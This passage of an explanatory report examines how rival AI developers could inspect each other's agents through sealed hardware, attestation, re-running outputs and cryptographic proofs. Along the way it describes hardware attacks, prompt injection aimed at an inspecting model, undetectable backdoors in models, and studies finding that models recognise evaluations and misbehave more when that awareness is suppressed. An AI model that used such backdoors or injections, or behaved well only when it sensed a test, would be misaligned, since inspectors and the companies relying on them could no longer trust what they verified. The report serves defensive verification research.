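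Cryptographers can already solve that problem without a model, but a model can also handle questions that nobody can turn into a formula. Shumailov and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database and may answer only yes or no. In the same way, A could ask whether anything in B's system prompt tells the agent to favour B when disk space runs short.

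The model must keep no memory between uses, both sides must be able to verify where information can flow, and the model must be good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues say that all three requirements can be met only partly. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of a thousand random networks gave neighbouring points different colours. When it called a colouring correct, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. Newer models would surely do better. But Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself, which suggests using an ordinary program to count how often B's agent opened its disks and a model to read the system prompt.

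Choosing the model is difficult. A and B have little reason to trust a model they can't examine, and full attestation practically requires an open-weight one. But each can then practise on a private copy until it finds wording that makes the model answer "no". A and B might agree on twenty open models and have the machine pick one at random after both have loaded their files. That would make it harder to practise in advance, although a trick that works on one model often works on others.

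### What agents do when they hear that they are sealed in

An AI agent can tell whether it is running in sealed hardware only from its input. Bottazzi and Park (2026) write in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that they became interested in this after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy. They expected secure negotiation to help AI players form alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

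They then had ten models act as an inventor's agent in an NDAI negotiation, which they call an "NDAI zone". The buyer's agent asked for the invention's full technical details. They tested each model in four situations, with five runs for each of ten inventions per situation, or 2,000 runs in all. In the first situation, they told the agent in its prompt that it was not in sealed hardware, and in the second, that it was. In the third and fourth, the agent also had to call a tool that checked the attestation, which either passed or failed. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

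| Model | Told it is not sealed | Told it is sealed | Told so, and check passes | Told so, and check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
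| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed than when the prompt merely stated that the hardware was secure. When the check passed, seven models disclosed more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its score, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed far less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can recognise danger but can't reliably recognise safety. The theory of NDAI agreements depends on agents recognising safety, because in it the seller's agent discloses everything once the hardware is secure.

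The conclusion may be slightly too strong. In the runs with a check, the agent also had a tool and an instruction to use it, so the check's result was not the only difference from the other runs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero in at least half of their runs with a passed check. Both are old models, and they may have had trouble using the tool rather than distrusted its result. An agent that withholds some details until it hears an offer may also be bargaining sensibly.

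Bottazzi and Park ran the models on ordinary machines, without sealed hardware, and wrote the attestation results themselves. The models had no way to tell, so B could deceive A's agent in the same way by showing it a false "passed". GPT-5.2 also disclosed over half of the invention on average when the prompt told it that messages might leak. A therefore shouldn't leave the decision to its agent. A's own conventional software, running on A's own computer, should check the attestation and send the secrets only if it passes.

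### Keeping the tests secret from the developer

Bucknall and colleagues warned that if developer A's tests ran on developer B's servers, B could train its agent on the tests. If the tests ran on A's servers instead, B would have to give A the agent's weights.

Sealed hardware could protect both B's agent and A's thousand games, since each side loads its own material and neither can read the other's. But each then has to worry about what the other loaded. B may fear that A's "games" contain code that copies the agent's weights. A can avoid this by supplying the games as plain text, which the agreed program reads but never executes. Plain text isn't enough for white-box inspection, because A's method of analysis may itself be a secret program. Shumailov and colleagues suggest letting a public model read private code inside the sealed machine and report whether the code breaks any of the other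 side's conditions. They call this a soft guarantee, and B would be unwise to rely on it to protect its weights.

B may also suspect that the games are unfair, since A could write games that no reasonable agent would pass and B would never see them. A should therefore publish a hash of its games beforehand and run its own agent through them too. If B disputes the result, an arbitrator can ask A for the games and use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the machine used.

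Repeated inspections gradually reveal information about the tests. If the machine reports a score out of 1,000, B can submit slightly different versions of its agent and keep every change that raises the score. After enough attempts, B will have trained its agent on the tests without having read any of them. Reporting only pass or fail slows this down, as does limiting B to, say, one attempt a month with new games each time.

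Tools can also leak the test. Forough and colleagues point out that the services an agent calls are usually outside the sealed area. If B's agent looks something up on B's servers during a game, B can read part of the test in the request. To prevent this, the inspecting program would have to imitate those services inside the machine, and a capable agent might notice the imitation and behave better than usual.

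### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 academic researchers published several physical attacks on sealed hardware. The attacker opens the server and fits a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips. The memory encryption turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text every time, so an attacker who watches the traffic can work out what some of it contains. In one attack, TEE.fail, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD do not claim that their products stop such attacks.

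A company that hosts the sealed machine has both of the things the researchers needed and can take as long as it likes, so B's weights would not be safe in a machine on A's premises. A stolen signing key is worse than one broken machine, because its holder can make an ordinary computer look sealed to anyone who checks. A and B could buy a machine together, keep it in a neutral building under joint guard, and accept signatures only from that machine. This would again require some of the custodian's staff, but they would only guard the machine and would not have to handle the weights.

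Other attacks don't require opening the machine. Schlegel and Sun list published attacks that exploit cache timing, speculative execution (in which the processor starts work that may not be needed), and the pattern in which a program reads its data. Chip makers issue fixes for many such flaws, and attestation shows which version a machine is running. A and B should agree on the oldest version they will accept.

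Both companies also have to trust the chip's maker. Duddu and He treat anything signed with the maker's key as genuine, so a maker that signed a false statement, willingly or under orders from its government, could expose every secret that relied on it. Two American companies may not mind relying on Intel and Nvidia, but a Chinese company probably would.

### Leaks through the permitted answer

Even perfect hardware would still release the inspection's answer, which can itself reveal secrets. A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact figure. If B may ask whether A's minimum price is above $64, then above $32 or $96 depending on the answer, and so on, B can find any whole-dollar price from $1 to $128 in seven questions. The companies should therefore fix the list of questions before anyone loads a secret, and take into account what earlier inspections have already revealed.

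Free-text answers are much riskier. Duddu and He ran three small models in sealed hardware and had them answer questions about private documents while withholding certain names and details. The models almost always withheld them when asked ordinary questions. When an automated method designed the questions to extract the secrets, two of the models revealed them every time and the third did so 59% of the time. The sealed hardware worked as intended throughout, but it only keeps outsiders from reading the memory and doesn't stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers.

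Duddu and He added two defences. They trained the models to resist such questions, which cut the leaks to between 12% and 21%. They then had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if it revealed a secret, which left between 1% and 3%. The figures may be slightly too low, because the model that judged whether an answer leaked was of the same type as the one that had checked it, and could have missed the same things. Even a 3% rate could help a persistent rival, who would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts about 95% of the time if each attempt had an independent 3% chance.

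People can also plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 attack in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without its user doing anything. In a mutual inspection, B could put a sentence in its system prompt that tells the inspecting model to quote A's tests in its report. A filter that lets through only "pass" or "fail" would block the quotation, but a planted sentence could still get the model to answer "pass".

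### The cryptography warning of December 2026

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the digital signature behind it. On 2 December 2026, the US agencies NSA and CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to methods that should resist quantum computers.

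The statement doesn't name the affected systems, so it gives no reason to think that anyone can now forge an attestation, but it doesn't rule that out either. The NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several widely used methods, but Matishak and Martin note that it doesn't describe them as broken. Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

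The signatures in particular warrant some caution. Intel's documentation specifies a signature based on a 256-bit elliptic curve for its attestations. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, quantum computers might break methods of this class within a few years, and experts think the NSA's warning shows that AI is increasing the risk. If someone learned to forge these signatures, B could present an ordinary computer as sealed hardware without opening a server, and A would send its weights to it.

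A later forgery wouldn't undo an inspection already finished on a genuine machine, but it would make the stored statement worthless as evidence unless someone had reliably recorded its date. Later decryption, however, could expose data sent for a finished inspection. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A spy who recorded A's weights on their way to the sealed machine might decrypt them years later. The weights would be out of date by then, but a training method sent the same way could still be useful.

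Two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic published a separate result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the replacements. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to the Hindustan Times article. Anthropic's method attacks the mathematics behind two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. It beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Reviewers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the quantum computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. So the result doesn't threaten attestation either, whether the hardware uses the old signatures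 or ML-DSA.

The cryptographers who reviewed it recommend combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which a method is easy to replace. A and B would therefore choose hardware that can sign each attestation in two such ways, if they can find it. Changing the method later may mean buying new chips.

### What it costs to run

Sealing a model in hardware slows it down very little. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of no more than 7% on Nvidia's H100 generation of chips, so a ten-hour test would take at most 42 minutes longer. In Duddu and He's tests, attestation took about 0.1% of the running time, even when the hardware signed every result separately.

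Those tests used models with 7 to 9 billion weights on a single graphics chip. A frontier model needs many chips, and the machine must also protect the data passing between them, so the 7% figure may not apply. Forough and colleagues list the overhead on graphics chips at the scale of large language models as an open problem.

Checking and rewriting answers to prevent leaks adds much more delay than running the models in sealed hardware. Duddu and He's models answered in 2 to 3 seconds. Checking an answer for leaks took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took a further 29.4 seconds. An inspection that reports only pass or fail needs neither step, which is another reason to prefer it.

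The alternative is to compute on encrypted data, which doesn't require trusting any hardware. Duddu and He cite a method that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would take about three and a half days.

Searching a rival's training data would be slow even in sealed hardware. If the program opens only the relevant records, someone watching the machine can often tell which ones they were. Duddu and He had the model read every record in the same order, which cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But this takes longer the more records there are, and they consider it too slow for more than 100,000. A large language model's training data contains billions of documents, so A could search only a small random sample, and a few planted examples would probably not be in it.

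## Proving that the inspected system is the one in use

Whatever method A uses to inspect B's agent, the result applies only to the files that B supplied. B could later run a different agent, or keep the same weights and add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to close its disks when space runs short. British officials had a similar problem with Huawei. They could read its source code but struggled to match it to the equipment that phone companies had installed.

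Most research on substitution is about a more ordinary fraud, in which a company sells access to an expensive model and secretly answers with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe several versions. The seller may use a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the advertised one that stores each weight less precisely (quantisation). It may also send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise questions from well-known tests and use the advertised model only for those.

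A seller has to substitute often to save much money, so a test of a few hundred replies has a good chance of catching it. Such a test is less likely to catch B, which may need to cheat only once, when A needs the disks most.

A can compare the agent's replies with what the inspected agent would probably write, or have someone re-run a sample of its work. A can also require an attestation or a mathematical proof with every message. The table shows what each method detects, assuming that the re-runs, attestations and proofs cover the weights, the system prompt and the list of tools.

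| What B does | Comparing replies | Re-running a sample | Attestation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a different model | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compresses the weights | Often not | Yes, with enough text | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a different model for a few messages | Not if they are rare | Only if the sample includes one | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrites the system prompt | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
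| Changes how a tool on its own servers works | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Leaves its disks closed after the agent agrees to open them | No | No | No | No |

### Comparing replies

Asking an agent which model it runs on is nearly useless. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family but not their size or whether they were compressed, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell compressed models' replies from those of the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

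A better test uses the claimed model's weights to measure how surprising each reply is. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, give each reply the score

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

Here *s* is the surprisal of a token, which is high if the claimed model gave that token a low probability. *H* is the average surprisal expected at that point under the claimed model, *σ*² is the variance of that surprisal, and the sums run over all the tokens in the reply. Most replies from the claimed model score near 0, and a score above 3 is suspicious.

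Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as more or less randomness in the choice of tokens, and these differences shift all the scores together. The test therefore starts by finding the randomness setting that best balances the scores around zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

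Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that appeared honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. They then simulated sellers who used a substitute for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of these sellers in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Two older tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none on short replies. Mei and colleagues had adapted both to allow for the same range of honest settings, so the comparison may understate the older tests' performance.

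The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model. When that release came from the developer's own platform and wrote longer replies, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. B could easily substitute an earlier version of its own agent.

The test was better at detecting when a service had added its own system prompt. It did so in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. It doesn't show what the prompt says, though, and an instruction that applies only when disk space runs short might not affect ordinary replies.

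Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees, so A could afford to run one every week. But if the audits were independent, a year of weekly audits at the service with the highest false-alarm rate would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A should therefore repeat the test before accusing anyone.

This test is hard to use between rivals for two reasons. First, whoever runs it needs the model's weights, so A can run it alone only if B's agent uses an open-weight model. Second, B knows which messages come from A, so it could have the inspected agent answer A's test questions and use another for real business. The rank-based paper recommends test questions that look like ordinary traffic. A could go further and score the replies it receives in real dealings.

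### Fixing the files in advance

The stronger methods need a fixed reference to compare the running agent with. B can provide one by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value that commits B to one exact file without revealing it. Hashing the file is a common way to make one.

Suppose B hashes its weights, system prompt and tool list separately, then hashes the three results together and publishes only the final hash. On Monday the prompt includes the line "Open the disks whenever A's agent does." On Tuesday B changes it to "Open the disks whenever A's agent does, unless space is short." The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

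| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1f90 | 7c1f90 |
| System prompt | e2a85d | 41b60c |
| Tool list | 09d3f7 | 09d3f7 |
| Published value | b5e814 | 2fa97e |

B has added only four words to a system whose weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but the published value is completely different. Correcting a spelling mistake would have changed it just as much, so A can't tell from the value whether the change matters. B can reveal the three separate codes to show that only the prompt is new. A neutral inspector can then read both versions of the prompt.

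Plain hashes can also reveal secrets. If A can guess all of B's prompt except the price limit, it can hash the prompt with every limit from $1 to $1,000 and see which result matches B's hash. B can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it.

An agent's memory is harder to fix in advance because it changes with every dealing. B could start each dealing with an empty memory, or publish a new value whenever the memory changes.

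None of this proves which files are running, because B could keep publishing Monday's value while using Tuesday's prompt. Someone still has to show that the agent's messages come from the files that match the published value.

### Re-running a sample

A custodian who holds the committed files can rerun the agent on the same inputs and check whether it produces the same replies. A has copies of every message it received, so B can't hide those messages by editing its logs.

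The replies won't always match, even if B is honest. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that an auditor who repeats a graphics chip's work on an ordinary processor may get slightly different numbers even if the chip computed correctly. This happens because chips round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a chip keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips add numbers in different orders depending on their design and on how many requests they are handling at once. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, although the software always picked the most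 likely token.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for checking whether a reply came from the stated model that tolerates rounding differences. To choose a token, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each candidate and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the weights and the seed can nearly always predict the choice. The verifier feeds in the original reply and predicts each token from the ones before it, so an early mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token didn't match, they measured the gap between its total and the predicted token's total. A small gap suggests rounding, while large or frequent gaps suggest a different model or setting.

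With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish weights compressed to 4 bits each from the originals almost perfectly. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers allowed for several types of chip, they could no longer reliably detect a small increase in randomness in one of the three models. B therefore has a reason to claim that it uses many kinds of chip, since it could then attribute more deviations to differences between them.

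B could remove most of this uncertainty by keeping better records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can exactly reproduce outputs from Nvidia chips if the software avoids one class of operations and the operator records the hardware and software set-up, including how many requests the chip handled together. The verifier can use the same hardware or imitate its rounding on ordinary processors. Tens to hundreds of processors are enough to check a sample, however much output the operator's system produces.

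B must not be free to choose the seeds. If its agent closes the disks in 1% of cases, B could try one seed after another until the agent does so. The reply would pass the check because the agent did produce it. A and B could each contribute a random number and derive the seed from both, provided each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

If B used another agent for 1% of its messages, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those messages about 95% of the time. But if B substituted only one decisive message out of 10,000, the same sample would miss it 97% of the time. The custodian should therefore re-run every message that commits either side to something important, and sample the rest.

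### Attestation with every message

Re-running usually happens afterwards, when the disks may already be closed. An attestation can come with the message, so A's software can reject any message that lacks a valid one.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a system of this kind for guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's messages and block unsafe ones. The guardrail runs in sealed hardware, and its code is public. For each reply, the hardware signs the hash of the guardrail program together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. The check detected the change in all ten trials in which the researchers altered a line of the guardrail's code, and in all 100 trials in which they altered the reply. The system made responses about 34% slower on average.

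The agent stays private, and its prompt isn't part of what the hardware measures. Under this design, B could replace the agent at any time and every attestation would still be valid. For A to know that B is using the inspected agent, the program must also hash the private files and include the hash in each signed statement. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on "attestable audits", which let users confirm that the model they are talking to is one that passed an audit.

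For some purposes a public guardrail may be enough. A and B could write a short program that controls the disks and blocks any instruction to close them before an agreed date. They would then need to trust the agents much less. This works for a rule that a program can apply exactly, but not for a judgement about content. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages. A developer can also study a public guardrail to find ways around it.

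Many companies rent a model over the internet instead of running their own. If B does this, sealed hardware on its premises can't show which weights produced a reply. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identity document that lists an agent's parts and how to verify each one. For a rented model, it uses a notarised record of the encrypted connection, which confirms that the text came from, say, OpenAI's servers. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI served the model it advertised, so A has to trust OpenAI on that. Notarising the connection typically makes a request take up to three times as long.

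Grigor and colleagues also warn that a company hosting an agent can delay or withhold its messages. B might run its agent ten times and send A only the reply it likes best, with a valid attestation. To prevent this, the sealed program could number each attempt and include the number in the signed statement.

### How a proof works

Unlike attestation, which depends on the maker of the chip, a cryptographic proof depends only on mathematics and on software that A can run itself. B commits to its weights, runs the model, and sends the reply with a proof that those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, A learns nothing else about the weights.

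*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies three components that recur in such proofs: the commitment, the lookup table and sumcheck. The lookup table handles steps that simple arithmetic can't express, by showing that each input appears with its output in an agreed table. Sumcheck lets A check an enormous sum without adding it up, and most of a language model's computation consists of such sums.

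Here is a tiny example. B has committed to four numbers, 1, 4, 3 and 10, and claims that they add up to 18. The formula

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*

gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The check has three steps.

1. B adds up the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends A the result, 5 + 8*x*. A puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 5 and 13, and confirms that they add up to 18.
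2. A picks a random number, say 7, and puts it in for *x*, which gives 61. B now sends *f*(7, *y*), which is 15 + 31*y*. A puts in 0 and 1, gets 15 and 46, and confirms that they add up to 61.
3. A picks another random number, say 5, and puts it in for *y*, which gives 170. B uses its commitment to prove that *f*(7, 5) is also 170.

If B had claimed a total of 20, it would have had to send a false line in the first step, such as 6 + 8*x*. Two different lines meet at at most one point, so a false line almost never agrees with the true one at a random number from a huge range. B would then have to lie again in the second step, and would almost certainly fail in the third. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 steps.

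B's messages in this example reveal something about the hidden numbers. A zero-knowledge proof masks them with random values, which takes extra work.

### What proofs cost now

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a much faster system for models of up to 32 billion weights, and describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed around the same time for a far larger model. The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same thing, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

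| System | Weights in the model | Reported speed | Seconds per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second | 0.009 | Yes |

At Sable's speed, proving a thousand disk-sharing games of 4,096 tokens each would take one graphics chip about 26 hours and cost $64. That is affordable for an inspection, although the proof takes more than 40 times as long as running the model.

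Sable suits open-weight models, because its proofs reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights completely. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only the token that follows a sequence of 1,024. A looser option covers every token of a reply. Limits of 20,000 proofs and 1,024 tokens are both low for a company that wants a proof with every message from a frontier agent, which may read hundreds of thousands of tokens before it acts.

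Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, so that there is exactly one right answer. This changes the model slightly. In Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model, the most likely token differed from the ordinary version's at about 14% of positions. B would therefore have to deploy the whole-number version, or A's proof would cover a different agent from the one A deals with.

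Sable's verifier also knows the prompt, which B would want to hide. In principle, the proof could treat the system prompt as another committed file.

Faster proofs give up some certainty or some secrecy. In the method described in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the owner commits to all the numbers in a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along selected paths through the network. In the same paper's tests, zkLLM, a full-proof method, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. But the faster method provides less certainty than a full proof, and each check reveals some of the weights.

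B can also prove a test score without showing its weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), B commits to its weights before A chooses the questions, so B can't train the agent to pass them. For questions totalling 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added up separate measurements of each type of operation on artificial data, so a complete proof on a real model might take longer.

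A would have to ask for a number that the program can calculate, such as how likely the agent is to choose "open" at a hundred points in a game. B sees the questions, so A needs new ones next time. The scheme also assumes that A knows the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Even if A has perfect proof that B is using the agent A inspected, that agent could still contain a backdoor that the inspection missed.

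Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. In their simplest construction, the model behaves differently when its input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. An inspector with black-box access would be extremely unlikely to trigger the backdoor by trying inputs. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that the inspector has limited computing power.

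An inspector who can read the whole program would notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also hid backdoors in the random numbers that a developer uses to set up two kinds of simple network, one based on random wave-like features and one with a single hidden layer of random weights. The inspector can't distinguish these networks from ones without backdoors, even with the weights and the training data. This result assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. It doesn't cover large language models, whose weights come from long training.

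In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An inspector can't work out how to trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights. Being impossible to trigger in this way is a weaker property than being undetectable, because the inspector might still notice an unusual structure in the weights and refuse to approve the agent.

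A can make such a backdoor harder to use by limiting what reaches B's agent. A digital signature takes up several hundred bits. If the agent receives only a few small numbers, such as the free space on each disk, a signature won't fit. A shorter trigger might fit, but an inspector could find it by trying every possible input. Limits like these are practical for sharing disks but not for an agent that has to read contracts.

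### Agents that recognise a test

B doesn't need a backdoor to pass inspection if its agent behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work, which is the case that matters to A.

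There is some evidence that recognising a test can change what an agent does. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to the idea of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, according to Anthropic's system card for it (2025). In early 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the alignment of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. These findings concern particular versions, and newer models may be better at recognising tests without mentioning it.

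The inspector can build tests from recorded dealings between A and B, using the real names, amounts and tools. With white-box access, it can also repeat Anthropic's experiment to see whether B's agent opens its disks less often when it no longer senses that it is being tested.

### When the owner overrules its agent

Even if B's agent passes every check and promises to open the disks, B's manager can still unplug them. No proof about the agent can prevent this, because the failure comes from the company rather than the agent.

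A can reduce what it stands to lose. If each side opens one terabyte at a time and waits for the other, neither can gain more than one terabyte by stopping. The companies could also give a sealed program the only key to the disks, or put money in escrow that B forfeits if the disks close early. Taking turns needs no special hardware, but it doesn't work for a decision that can't be divided, such as whether to sign a merger.

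### When to inspect again

A and B should agree beforehand which changes require a new inspection. New weights justify a full inspection. For a new line in the prompt, it may be enough for the inspector to read the change and run a hundred games. A new tool needs its own examination, since the old tests never used it. The companies should also set a date for the next full inspection even if the published value stays the same, because tools on B's servers can change without affecting it.

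Some signs should prompt an earlier check, though most have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The published value changes | A routine update | Which file is different |
| Fewer tokens match when the custodian re-runs messages | New chips or software | Whether they match on the new set-up |
| Attestations arrive late or stop | A faulty server | Whether B was sending messages by another route |
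| Replies become much faster | Fewer users, or better chips | A larger sample of re-run messages |
| The agent closes its disks when the stakes are highest | A real shortage of space | Records of free space at the time |
| Researchers publish a flaw in the chips or the proof software | The flaw affects everyone | Whether B could have used it before the fix |

During the check, A's agent should treat B's agent as uninspected. It can keep exchanging small amounts of disk space but shouldn't open anything that A can't risk losing. B will want a deadline for the check, since otherwise A could use a minor update as an excuse to keep its own disks closed.

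## Inspection between rival states

Rival companies can have an arbitrator settle a dispute about an inspection and a court punish whoever leaks a secret, but rival states have no judge that both must obey. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself. A state that catches the other cheating can often do little more than stop keeping its own side of the deal. Companies can also both buy their chips from Nvidia, whereas each state suspects the other of tampering with chips. Each state therefore needs evidence that convinces its own experts, from equipment those experts trust.

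Arms-control inspectors have worked under these conditions for decades, and have tried several ways of checking a secret object without learning the secret.

### Information barriers

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked much the same in its launch canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this as an example of a physical measurement that trained experts can check against an objective standard.

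Confirming that a container holds a real warhead is more delicate, because a full measurement of the energies of the gamma rays from its plutonium would help a physicist work out the weapon's design. The host (the state that owns the warhead) wants to show only the result of the check. An information barrier puts the detector and a small computer in a closed box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits and lights a green or red lamp. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes that could check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount.

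The host has reason to worry that the box stores the measurement or sends it out by a hidden radio. The inspectors also have reason to distrust the box, because the host could have rigged it to show a green light whatever it measures, and they can't see the measurement to check.

One answer is to choose the measuring equipment at random. The host builds ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one for the measurement and take some of the others home to dismantle. The box they used stays on site because it may still hold the measurement. Suppose the host rigs three of the ten and the inspectors take four home. The inspectors have a 30% chance of using a rigged box, and if they do, there is about a 28% chance that neither of the other two rigged boxes is among the four. The host therefore has about an 8% chance of cheating undetected.

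This works only if the inspectors can tell whether a device has been rigged when they open it, which is doubtful with modern chips. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. Nobody in 1975 had a reason to rig the chip for such inspections, but it could not run any current AI model.

Britain and Norway practised the wider procedure. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty Britain must not help it get any, so a leak would have been serious for both. In their first large exercise, in Norway in 2009, the Norwegians played the nuclear state and the British played the inspectors, with a radioactive cobalt source standing in for plutonium. The inspectors used seals and a jointly designed information barrier to track a mock weapon as it was dismantled. A second exercise,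 in Britain in 2010, reversed the roles and focused on how to let inspectors move around a secret site.

The exercises suggested that inspectors could keep track of an object they weren't allowed to see, but didn't show how inspectors could confirm that it was a real weapon to begin with. No treaty has yet applied these methods to the dismantling of real warheads, which makes them a weaker precedent than they might seem.

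### Comparing warheads without seeing them

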